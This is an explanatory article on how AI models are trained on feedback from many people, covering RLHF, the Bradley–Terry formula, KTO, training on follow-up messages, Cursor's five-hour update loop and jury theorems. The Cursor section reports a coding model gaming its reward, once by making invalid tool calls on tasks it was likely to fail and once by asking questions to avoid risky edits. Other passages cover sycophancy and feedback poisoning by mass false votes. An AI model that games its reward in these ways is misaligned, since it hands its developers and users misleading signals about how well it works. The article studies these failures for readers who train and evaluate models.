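# How AI systems learn from the feedback and corrections of many people at once

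## What it means for one model to learn from many people

Pooled learning means training one shared model, or one shared store of knowledge, on feedback from many people. The large chat assistants all depend on it to some degree. Hired raters compare answers, users press a thumbs-up button or type a correction, and programmers keep or delete code a model wrote for them. A developer then uses some of these judgments to change a model that everyone shares. A correction source is any person, group or account whose feedback enters this process. Feedback is explicit when someone gives a judgment on purpose, such as a rating, and implicit when the developer infers it from behaviour, such as a user rephrasing a question that got a poor answer.

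A person learns from comparatively few teachers, and a teacher's mistake spreads slowly. A schoolteacher who has a date wrong may mislead one class a year, and some of those pupils will later learn the right date from a book or a colleague. A shared model can learn from the judgments of millions of people, and any change those judgments make to the model, good or bad, reaches every user of the new version.

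Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the founders of modern neural networks, has given the best-known account of why digital systems can pool what they learn. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he argues that the difference lies in hardware. In analog hardware of the kind that biology uses, what a system has learned depends on the quirks of one physical device, so a younger system can acquire it only by imitating an older one's outputs, a process he calls "slow and painful". A digital model, by contrast, can run as identical copies on many machines. Each copy looks at different data and works out how its own internal numbers should change, and then all of them apply the average of the changes. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." In an interview with the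 journalist Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimated that copies of a model with a trillion connections share around a trillion bits.

The argument accurately describes training, where developers split the data across many machines and combine the results. It is less accurate for the copies that answer the public, because those copies do not normally share what they learn from users. It also concerns only the speed and volume of learning, not accuracy, since averaging the copies preserves a falsehood that most of them were trained on.

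### From human comparisons to an updated model

The numbers averaged across the copies are the model's weights. A neural network consists of units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights start random and that training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. Most of a language model's training is pretraining on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A developer can fine-tune all the weights, or leave them unchanged and train a small set of additional weights called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter.

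The standard way to turn people's opinions into new weights is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The classic example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Later systems vary its recipe. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for about 13,000 training prompts. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The last stage involved no people. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring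 answers more likely. Adjusting a model towards the answers people preferred is called preference tuning. The team could then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

The method worked well by its own measure. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the last stage of training relies on the reward model's estimate of the contractors' opinions, and will amplify any errors in that estimate across prompts that nobody rated. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers (at most 200 from any one account), while the judgments came from the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked the results about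 as much as those who had, which is some evidence that the model hadn't just learned the quirks of the people who trained it, though the researchers call that experiment preliminary.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model has to turn statements such as "A is better than B" into scores. Nearly all of them do it with a formula that Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each answer a score r and says how often people should prefer one answer to another:

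P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that raters choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since the formula uses only the gap. It predicts an even split when the gap is 0, and about 95% for A when the gap is 3.

Training reverses this process by starting with the raters' choices and looking for scores that make those choices as probable as possible. For each choice, the reward model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Picking B also changes the gap between the scores about 2.7 times as much as picking A. A judgment that contradicts the current scores therefore has more effect than one that confirms them, which is desirable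 if the correction is right.

The formula assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists its assumptions as follows: preferences are transitive, one number per answer determines them, and it doesn't matter which rater gave the judgment. Fang and colleagues explain the restriction by counting. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and in principle each pair could have its own preference rate, but the formula describes all 45 with nine free numbers. It cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

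The assumption about raters is the more serious one for pooled learning. If 70 people out of 100 firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, the best-fitting gap is 0.85. The gap is also 0.85 if all 100 people mildly prefer A and would each choose it seven times in ten. Preference tuning therefore pushes the model towards A for everyone, whether the public is divided or unsure. The problem lies partly in the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot reveal which types of rater are present, and that identifying them takes rankings of three or more. Statisticians have versions of the formula that allow several groups, each with its own scores, but Fang and colleagues describe these as notoriously hard to analyse.

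### Four places to keep a correction

Some corrections don't go through a reward model, and most never change the model's weights. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong opening hours for a town library and a user corrects it. The system can store that correction in any of four places, and the choice determines its scope, meaning the users, topics and situations the learned change applies to.

| Where the correction is | Whose answers change | For how long |
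|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The user who made it | Until the conversation ends |
| One user's memory | The same user, in later conversations too | Until the user or the system deletes the note |
| A memory or document that all users share | Anyone whose question leads the system to look it up | Until someone edits the entry |
| The weights | Everyone who uses that version of the model | Until later training overwrites it or the developer goes back to an earlier version |

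Within a conversation, a user's correction is part of the text the model reads before it writes its next reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) observes that current models often revise an answer successfully after a correction, and that developers typically discard the exchange afterwards.

An AI system's memory of a user is stored in a database separate from the model's weights. Transformer gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which stores notes from past chats and can consult them much as it would an attached file, without changing its weights. Space for these notes is limited, so systems summarise them, and repeated summarising loses information. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) found that 36.8% of the knowledge was left after three rounds of summarising, compared with 80.4% when the same material went into the weights.

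A shared memory, such as a company's knowledge base or a set of lessons that many AI agents draw on, is convenient because it consists of text. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that people can inspect it, edit it and transfer it from one agent to another. Somebody who finds the wrong library hours can delete the line. A model's weights contain no single line to delete, because training spreads the effect of a correction over many numbers that also serve other purposes. A change meant for one library may therefore alter answers about other libraries or unrelated subjects.

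Updating a model's weights has an advantage over adding examples to its context when the model must learn a way of behaving. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that had to follow a set of rules while an adversary tried to talk it out of them. The model succeeded in 27% of cases unaided, 24% with past examples in its context, and 75% with continual updates to an adapter, using the best of three training methods. The test covered one small model and 100 scenarios, and an automatic checker supplied the feedback. It therefore shows what weight updates can do when feedback is reliable, and feedback from many users is often less reliable.

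### How often the weights change, and why not more often

In 2026 the leading chat models still learn in occasional batches. Transformer reports that developers fine-tune them in large blocks before release and that the weights then stay fixed, so telling the model that it did a good job does not change them. The company may use that feedback later to train a successor. A few systems update much more often. The prominent commercial example is the code editor Cursor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that new checkpoints of its coding model appear as often as every five hours. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights that a developer can test, release or restore. Some research prototypes, such as CLaaS, update an adapter while the model is in use.

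The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. New training changes weights that older abilities depend on, and performance on the older material can fall sharply. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an underlying conflict between plasticity, the capacity to learn new things, and stability, the capacity to retain old ones. The damage extends beyond facts. In one benchmark covered by the survey, training on a sequence of new tasks also eroded a model's instruction following and safety training.

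O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured the effect in about the simplest setting possible. They taught a model of four billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another (for instance, that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C), and then asked about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training for each fact had repeated a bare statement of it, and 46% when the training had used 24 varied restatements and examples. Whether the model retained a fact depended on how the team taught the later facts, and how they had taught the fact itself made no clear difference. If this carries over to larger models, whether one user's correction lasts depends on how the developer trains the model on everybody else's afterwards. The model without any of this training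 scored 91%, on a more lenient marking scheme, when it had the relevant fact in its prompt, which is a good reason to keep facts such as library hours in a document the model can read.

Developers can partly remedy forgetting, usually with replay, which mixes old training material in with the new. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar when preference tuning made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tests. But replay needs the original data, and Han, Song and Park (2026) note in *A Deafening Silence* that people who adapt somebody else's model often cannot get it. They traced much of the forgetting to the numbers the network uses to score possible next words, specifically words that rarely occur in the new data. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven setups where training was stable. Because some forgetting remains,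 a careful developer trains on corrections together with older material and tests the resulting checkpoint on much more than the corrections covered.

### Independent, shared and deliberate errors

Forgetting can spoil a good correction. Corrections are also often wrong, and how much harm they do depends on how different people's errors are related.

Independent errors are mistakes that each person makes separately, such as misreading a question or pressing the wrong button. Suppose 100 raters all think answer A is better than answer B, but each presses the wrong button one time in ten. The vote is then roughly 90 to 10, which gives a Bradley–Terry gap of about 2.2 in favour of A, so the reward model ranks the answers correctly. Adding more raters makes the correct ranking more certain.

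Shared, or correlated, errors are mistakes that different people tend to make together. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two plausible examples: raters may mistake length for helpfulness, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. If 90 of 100 raters prefer B, the wrong answer, because it sounds more confident, the gap is again 2.2 but now favours B, and adding raters makes that estimate more certain. This is one route to sycophancy, in which a model tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

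Politeness can also produce a shared error. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small models every night on the attempts that simulated users seemed to have approved of. In customer-service tasks, where customers could not see whether the job had been done, 80% of the attempts used for training were failures that the customer had thanked the assistant for. In an online-shopping task, a version that counted polite resignation as approval ruined three of its five trial runs. Each model had a single simulated user, but pooling feedback from many users would not have helped, because thanks for a failure are no more informative when more customers give them.

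Deliberate errors come from people who want the model to learn something false or harmful, a practice known as feedback poisoning. Transformer gives it as one reason to be glad that chat models do not update on every reaction, because bad actors could easily push such a model into racism. An attacker with enough accounts can submit enough false judgments to outvote the honest raters without persuading any of them. In the example with 90 votes for A and 10 for B, 80 false votes for B create a tie, and one more puts B ahead.

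## How reactions and corrections become training signals

The Bradley–Terry formula requires a person's choice between two answers to the same prompt. Developers pay raters to make these comparisons. Ordinary users rarely make them, since most see only one answer, but they react in other ways, such as giving a thumbs-down, rephrasing a question or keeping an edit. Developers can train on these reactions too, but the methods differ in how much of the original reaction they preserve when converting it into numbers.

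### What each kind of feedback reveals

People seldom press thumbs buttons, even though it takes very little effort. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covered 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Users also decide for themselves whether to rate and which exchanges to rate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, notes that thumbs ratings may over-represent both very good and very bad exchanges.

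The design of feedback buttons also affects what a developer can learn from them. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study by academic researchers and eBay, examined 40 products with generative AI features. Eight had no feedback tool. The others almost always collected complaints but collected praise less often or in less detail, and only some listed harm, bias or offensive content as a reason for complaining. The researchers then tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, who disagreed about whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons referred to the text they had just seen or to the whole feature. Some of those asked to report a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, didn't use the buttons because they saw them as a simple vote. The group was small and came from one company's customers, but if others behave the same way, data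 from these buttons will contain fewer reports of harm than users could have given.

Numerical ratings have a different weakness, which is that users tend to score generously. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), users gave many perfect fives when asked to rate a chat they had just finished. An AI interviewer also questioned them about the chat, and a program then scored it from their answers, giving many ones and twos.

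Comparisons avoid the problem of lenient ratings, because even a lenient rater has to pick one answer. But the choice doesn't show whether either answer was good, or what was wrong with the rejected one. The main sources of comparisons are hired raters and visitors to sites such as Chatbot Arena, where people ask two anonymous models the same question and rank the replies. Many of these visitors come to test the models, and their questions differ from those of people with a task to finish.

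A rewritten answer contains the most information because it shows what the person wanted. A developer can fine-tune a model on it directly, but writing one takes time and some knowledge of the subject. OpenAI paid contractors to write them for InstructGPT.

Users often correct a model in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, and WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. In the 109 conversations the researchers annotated by hand, more than half of the users' messages in later turns contained feedback. Most of it was negative. Users rephrased the request, said the answer was wrong, corrected it, or asked for something missing. Praise was rare. The annotations don't capture the reactions of people who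 gave up after the first answer, because they sent no further messages.

Training on this feedback at scale requires software to find it first, and the software makes many mistakes. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the fully annotated conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback.

What people do with an answer can be more informative than what they write about it, particularly as customers will thank an assistant for work it failed to do. A programmer who keeps a model's edit shows approval without having to rate it, so this signal covers nearly everyone who uses the tool. But the signal is ambiguous, because people also keep bad code they haven't tested yet and delete good code when their plans change.

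### Training on single votes: KTO

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that can learn from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, given by different users to answers to different questions, without needing comparisons between answers. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and are more sensitive to losses than to gains of the same size. KTO also uses a reference point, and it lets the developer decide how to weigh gains against losses.

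Training starts with a frozen copy of the model, which stays as it was. For each rated answer y to a prompt x, the first step is to calculate how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

r = log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the frozen copy's probability. The value of r starts at 0 for every answer and becomes positive if that answer becomes more likely.

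The second step is to estimate the reference point, z₀, which measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the frozen copy. Because an exact calculation would be slow, Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt, average r over these mismatched pairs, and use 0 if the average is negative.

The third step gives each rated answer a value v, and the loss is the average shortfall from the highest possible value:

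for a thumbs-up: v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))

for a thumbs-down: v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

loss = average of (λ − v), where λ is λ_D for a thumbs-up and λ_U for a thumbs-down

Here σ is the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that the Bradley–Terry formula uses. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much approvals and disapprovals count, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. The loss falls when approved answers become more likely, and disapproved ones less likely, relative to the reference point.

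Suppose both weights are 1, β is 0.1, z₀ is 1 and an answer has an r of 5. The logistic function of 0.1 × (5 − 1) is 0.60, so the loss is 0.40 if the user gave the answer a thumbs-up. With a thumbs-down, the value is 0.40 and the loss is 0.60, and training pushes r down to reduce it.

The reference point, z₀, discourages crude solutions. If a model makes approved answers more likely by, for instance, favouring long text everywhere, long answers to other people's questions also become more likely, z₀ rises, and the improvement cancels out. To make progress, the model has to learn what distinguishes the approved answers. Removing z₀ from the formula lowered one model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 53.5% to 49.5%.

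A reward model learns most from choices that contradict its current scores. In KTO, a vote has the most effect when r is close to z₀, and its effect shrinks in both directions as the curve flattens. With β at 0.1, a gap of 50 between r and z₀ leaves a vote with under 3% of its maximum effect. Votes with equal weights start with equal influence because r is 0 for all of them. A vote loses influence if training on other examples moves the model far against it, or far in its favour, in which case the model has little left to learn from it. This protects the model from mislabelled examples and stray clicks, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn.

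When people disagree about the same two answers, KTO with equal weights pushes the model towards the majority's choice, as a reward model does, so a large number of false votes can sway it too.

Weighting approvals and disapprovals separately compensates for unequal numbers of each, which matters when feedback tools mostly collect complaints. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the total weight of the approvals should usually be 1 to 1.5 times that of the disapprovals. With 1,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down, each thumbs-up would count 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs-down. They suggest giving disapprovals more total weight than approvals where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic language.

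The team mainly compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with one billion to 30 billion weights. On GSM8K, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. A model with seven billion weights trained with KTO still beat its DPO counterpart after the team discarded up to 90% of the approved answers. However, the team took the votes from public sets of comparisons, counting each preferred answer as approved and each rejected one as disapproved, rather than collecting them from thumbs buttons.

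Results with real users' reactions were less impressive. Liu and colleagues applied KTO to praise and complaints that GPT-4o-mini had detected in conversations. With the WildChat data, the model Mistral-7B improved from 3.09 to 5.08 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Vicuna-7B hardly changed on MT-Bench and fell from 26.0 to 24.3 on WildBench, a harder test made from real requests. The difference from the original results must come partly from the feedback itself and partly from the software that detected it. KTO is still used where single labels are easier to get than pairs. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

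### Training on follow-up messages

A downvote marks an answer as bad without identifying the bad part. Follow-up messages often do identify it, and Kleine Buening and colleagues found a way to train on them without ratings or a reward model. Their method is a form of self-distillation, which trains a model to match the output it would produce if it had extra information, in this case the user's next message.

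In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and demands a YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for only YES or NO.

1. The system records the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) of its reply when it had only the original question.
2. The system adds the complaint to the question, labelled as a future message from the user, and has the same model work out the probability of each token of the same reply again. The model writes nothing new.
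3. For each token, the system subtracts the logarithm of the first probability from the logarithm of the second. The result, called the advantage, is positive if the complaint made the token more likely and negative if it made it less likely.
4. The system updates the weights so that, given only the question, the model becomes more likely to produce the tokens with positive advantages and less likely to produce those with negative ones.

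In symbols, the advantage of token i is

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)

where x is the conversation so far, y is the reply and o is the follow-up. Suppose the model at first gave a probability of 0.60 to the comma after "YES", and 0.05 once it had the complaint. The advantage is −2.5. If the probability of "YES" itself rose from 0.70 to 0.80, its advantage is +0.13. Training discourages the extra words strongly and leaves the correct one almost alone.

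The method also works when a user's next message is unrelated to the answer. When a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout, so the exchange had almost no effect on the model.

For the main test, the team trained on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. These supplied about 50,000 examples, each consisting of a reply and the message that followed it. The team then repeated the training with 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights.

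| Test | Before training | After filtered conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general quality of answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

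The gains are small, and with random conversations they mostly shrink to a point or less, with a slight loss in mathematics and code. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained more on AlpacaEval (from 37.9 to 46.1) but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 in mathematics and code. Still, the logs came from public conversations with older OpenAI models, and nobody had labelled any reply as good or bad. The improvement did not come from copying those replies, since fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on them directly halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9.

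The method relies on how the model interprets the follow-up and does not separately test whether the user is right. If the model accepts a false correction in one conversation, training can spread the error to everyone else's conversations, unless the developer updates only on feedback that has passed some check. Kleine Buening and colleagues say the method does not by itself distinguish benign from adversarial signals.

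Matters of taste raise a similar problem. In another experiment, a simulated user wanted short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 interactions, the updated model's summaries beat the original's more than 85% of the time. That update is useful if the model serves only one person, but in a shared model it would impose that person's taste on people who prefer detail.

### Two studies of whether user feedback helps

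Two research groups have tested directly whether what users say improves a model's answers, and they reached different conclusions. Liu and colleagues published the earlier and more sceptical study in July 2025. They took conversations in which a user had complained. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, then answered each request twice, once using the complaint and once from scratch, and a reward model chose between the two answers. In the LMSYS data, the answer that used the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, and 19% when it was given only the original request.

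Training on answers that used people's complaints gave mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on new answers to 20,000 WildChat requests that had led to complaints. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 6.09 to 6.86 when those answers used the complaints, and to 6.38 when they did not. Its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 23.4 with the complaints, but rose to 28.0 without them. Training on answers to randomly chosen requests raised the WildBench score slightly more, to 28.7. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow precise instructions less closely.

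The researchers also found that users sometimes praise harmful answers, so a developer who trained on all praise would reinforce those answers. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests picked at random. When the researchers read them, they found users praising models for complying with requests the models should have refused, sometimes to coax them into going further. Not all praise was of this kind, and in WildChat the praised answers tended to follow the best-written prompts.

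*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) makes the case for user feedback with a test in which the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult prompts and had an AI create 2,000 faulty versions, each with one of four kinds of error, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. Each faulty answer came with simulated feedback. Two models then tried to improve the answers with and without the feedback. The researchers repeated the exercise with 1,000 real complaints from public conversations.

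| Answers in which the model fixed the problem | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, large model (Gemini 3 Flash) | 86% | 96% |
| Inserted errors, small model (Qwen3-8B) | 49% | 81% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

(For the small model on inserted errors, the paper also gives 43% and 78% in another place. The gap is about the same.)

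The small model fixed more of the inserted errors when the feedback was more specific. It fixed 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys. It fixed 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to correct it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also offer an explanation for the earlier disappointing results. They had a strong AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the improved answers in pairs, much as Liu and colleagues had used a reward model. The judge preferred the large model's answers written without feedback to those written with it, by 38% to 27% with the rest tied, even though fewer of the answers without feedback had fixed the error. When only the large model's answer with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that answer in 55% of cases with inserted errors and 34% of cases with real complaints. It tended to reward improvements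 in style, and it did worst on problems that a model could not solve without help, where feedback can add the most.

This considerably weakens the 48% and 19% figures from 2025. The training results are harder to dismiss, because the same AI judge, GPT-4, scored both benchmarks and found a benefit from the complaints on one of them. The 2026 study trained no models, and its evidence on real complaints is weaker than its percentages make it seem. An AI decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. Its decisions agreed closely with a human's on the inserted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the kappa was only 0.24 on the real complaints. The test also favors a model that has read the complaint, even if the user was mistaken, because it measures whether the model responded to the complaint.

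Differences in the feedback they used help reconcile the two studies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded praise, so their results don't support training on it. They also discarded complaints that applied only to the person who made them, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. An AI filter judged that only 48% of the real complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. Specific complaints about errors that anyone would recognise therefore seem well worth learning from. Most of the doubts concern praise, personal preferences and feedback that software has misread.

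### Cursor's five-hour training loop

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on what programmers do with the code it writes. Jackson and colleagues, who work on the system, describe a five-hour training cycle. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of the model, and the company gathers billions of tokens of these interactions. It converts the responses into rewards, which depend partly on the edits the model makes, and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. Before release, the new version must pass tests, including the company's own CursorBench, that check whether it has become noticeably worse. If it passes, users get it and the next cycle begins.

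The company works this quickly because feedback is most useful for training the model that received it. If the company waited for weeks, it would be correcting the current checkpoint for the behavior of an old one. Jackson and colleagues add that the reward is noisy even with fresh data and that training needs large batches to make progress, which means that a single programmer's reaction has little effect.

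The company compared the updated model with the existing one in an A/B test, which gave the two models to different users. With the updated model, the measure of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the training signals, so they are evidence that the loop improves what it aims at, which is somewhat different from evidence that the code is more correct.

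Composer also learned to game its reward in at least two ways. In one case, the company had at first left out of the training data any example with an invalid tool call, which is a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. A failed task with an invalid call therefore avoided the bad score that failure normally earned, and the model began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

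In the other case, Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so a bad edit could lower the score, while asking a question instead could not. Asking is sensible if a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and write the code, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. The company noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Users might also keep a larger share of a model's edits if it attempts only safe ones, so a rise in kept edits is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model edits.

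Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved than in a simulated test, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. That is plausible for failures that users can see. But the broken calls exploited a rule for discarding examples from the training data, and a user's annoyance could not affect the score of a discarded example.

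Users of Cursor's Composer model usually respond within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects models to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. The models would then have fewer judgments to learn from, but each would be about a finished piece of work.

### Citations as feedback from a community

Scientists judge each other's work over years, and citations are a public record of those judgments. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a model to predict which research will prove influential, an approach they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. From 2.1 million papers, they assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. Matching by field and period keeps the model from learning merely that older papers and papers in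 larger fields collect more citations.

The judge model reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, reasons about them and picks one. It gets a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. In testing, it was marked correct only if it picked the right paper whichever of the two was shown first. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion weights from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model from OpenAI. On papers published after the training period, it reached 83.1%.

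The judge learned more than what attracts citations. Training also raised its accuracy in predicting which of two conference submissions had received better scores from peer reviewers, from 76.8% to 88.5%. Gains of 8 to 12 percentage points remained when the researchers compared papers linked to the same academic or papers on closely matched topics, so fame and fashionable subjects cannot explain all of the improvement.

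The team then used a smaller version of the judge as a reward model to train a second model, which proposes research ideas. For each starting paper, this model writes several ideas, the judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. After training, a panel of three AI models preferred the model's ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. But the figure was already 73.0% when an ordinary model with no training on citations acted as the judge, so citations account for the 8.5-point difference. Nobody has tested whether the ideas work.

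A citation count combines decisions by many people who know the subject, so it is a more considered signal than a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But citations accumulate slowly and reflect what a community has noticed so far. Tong and colleagues point out that some important papers attract few citations at first. If such a paper still has few citations when the data are collected, the judge learns to rank it below a paper that will matter less.

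## When averaging many judgments cancels errors, and when it does not

Training on citation counts or pooled ratings makes sense only if many people's judgments, taken together, are more accurate than one person's. This depends on how often each person is right and on whether people tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first theorem on this subject in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, the theorem applies to a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly (competence), and that one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely (independence). If both conditions hold, a larger group is more likely to choose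 correctly, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

For an odd number of voters n, the probability is

P(majority correct) = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), over every k greater than n/2

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Take 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time. On average about 61 of them will be right, and the number seldom falls more than ten below that, so it nearly always reaches the 51 that a majority needs. The majority is right about 98% of the time. With 11 such judges the figure is 75%, and with three it is 65%. Much weaker judges can do as well in larger numbers: 10,001 people who are each right 51% of the time also produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

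If each of the 101 judges is instead right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding judges makes it worse. A developer would do far better to ask one judge at random. Raters can easily be wrong more often than right when they share a popular misconception or a liking for answers that flatter them.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019), in a paper also called *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two conditions are in tension, and that its suggestion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises. Suppose, as a made-up example, that judges are right 70% of the time on four questions out of five, and 20% of the time on the fifth, where the obvious answer is wrong. Each judge is right 60% of the time overall, but the majority of a very large crowd is right on only 80% of the questions, because it reliably gets the misleading ones wrong. The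 majority is also larger on those questions, with 80% of the votes for the wrong answer, compared with 70% for the right answer on the ordinary ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann do defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones.

### The effective number of judges

A formula gives the damage from correlated errors like these in terms of c, the average correlation over all pairs of judges. Each judge has a record covering many questions, with a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. The correlation between two judges' records is 0 if their mistakes coincide only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same questions.

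If each judge's error has variance v, the average of n judges has variance

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)c)

The average of m fully independent judges has variance v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With 1,000 judges and a correlation of 0.1, m, the effective number of independent judges, is 1,000 / 100.9, or about ten. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work in the 1960s on survey sampling, where people in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

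| Number of judges | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
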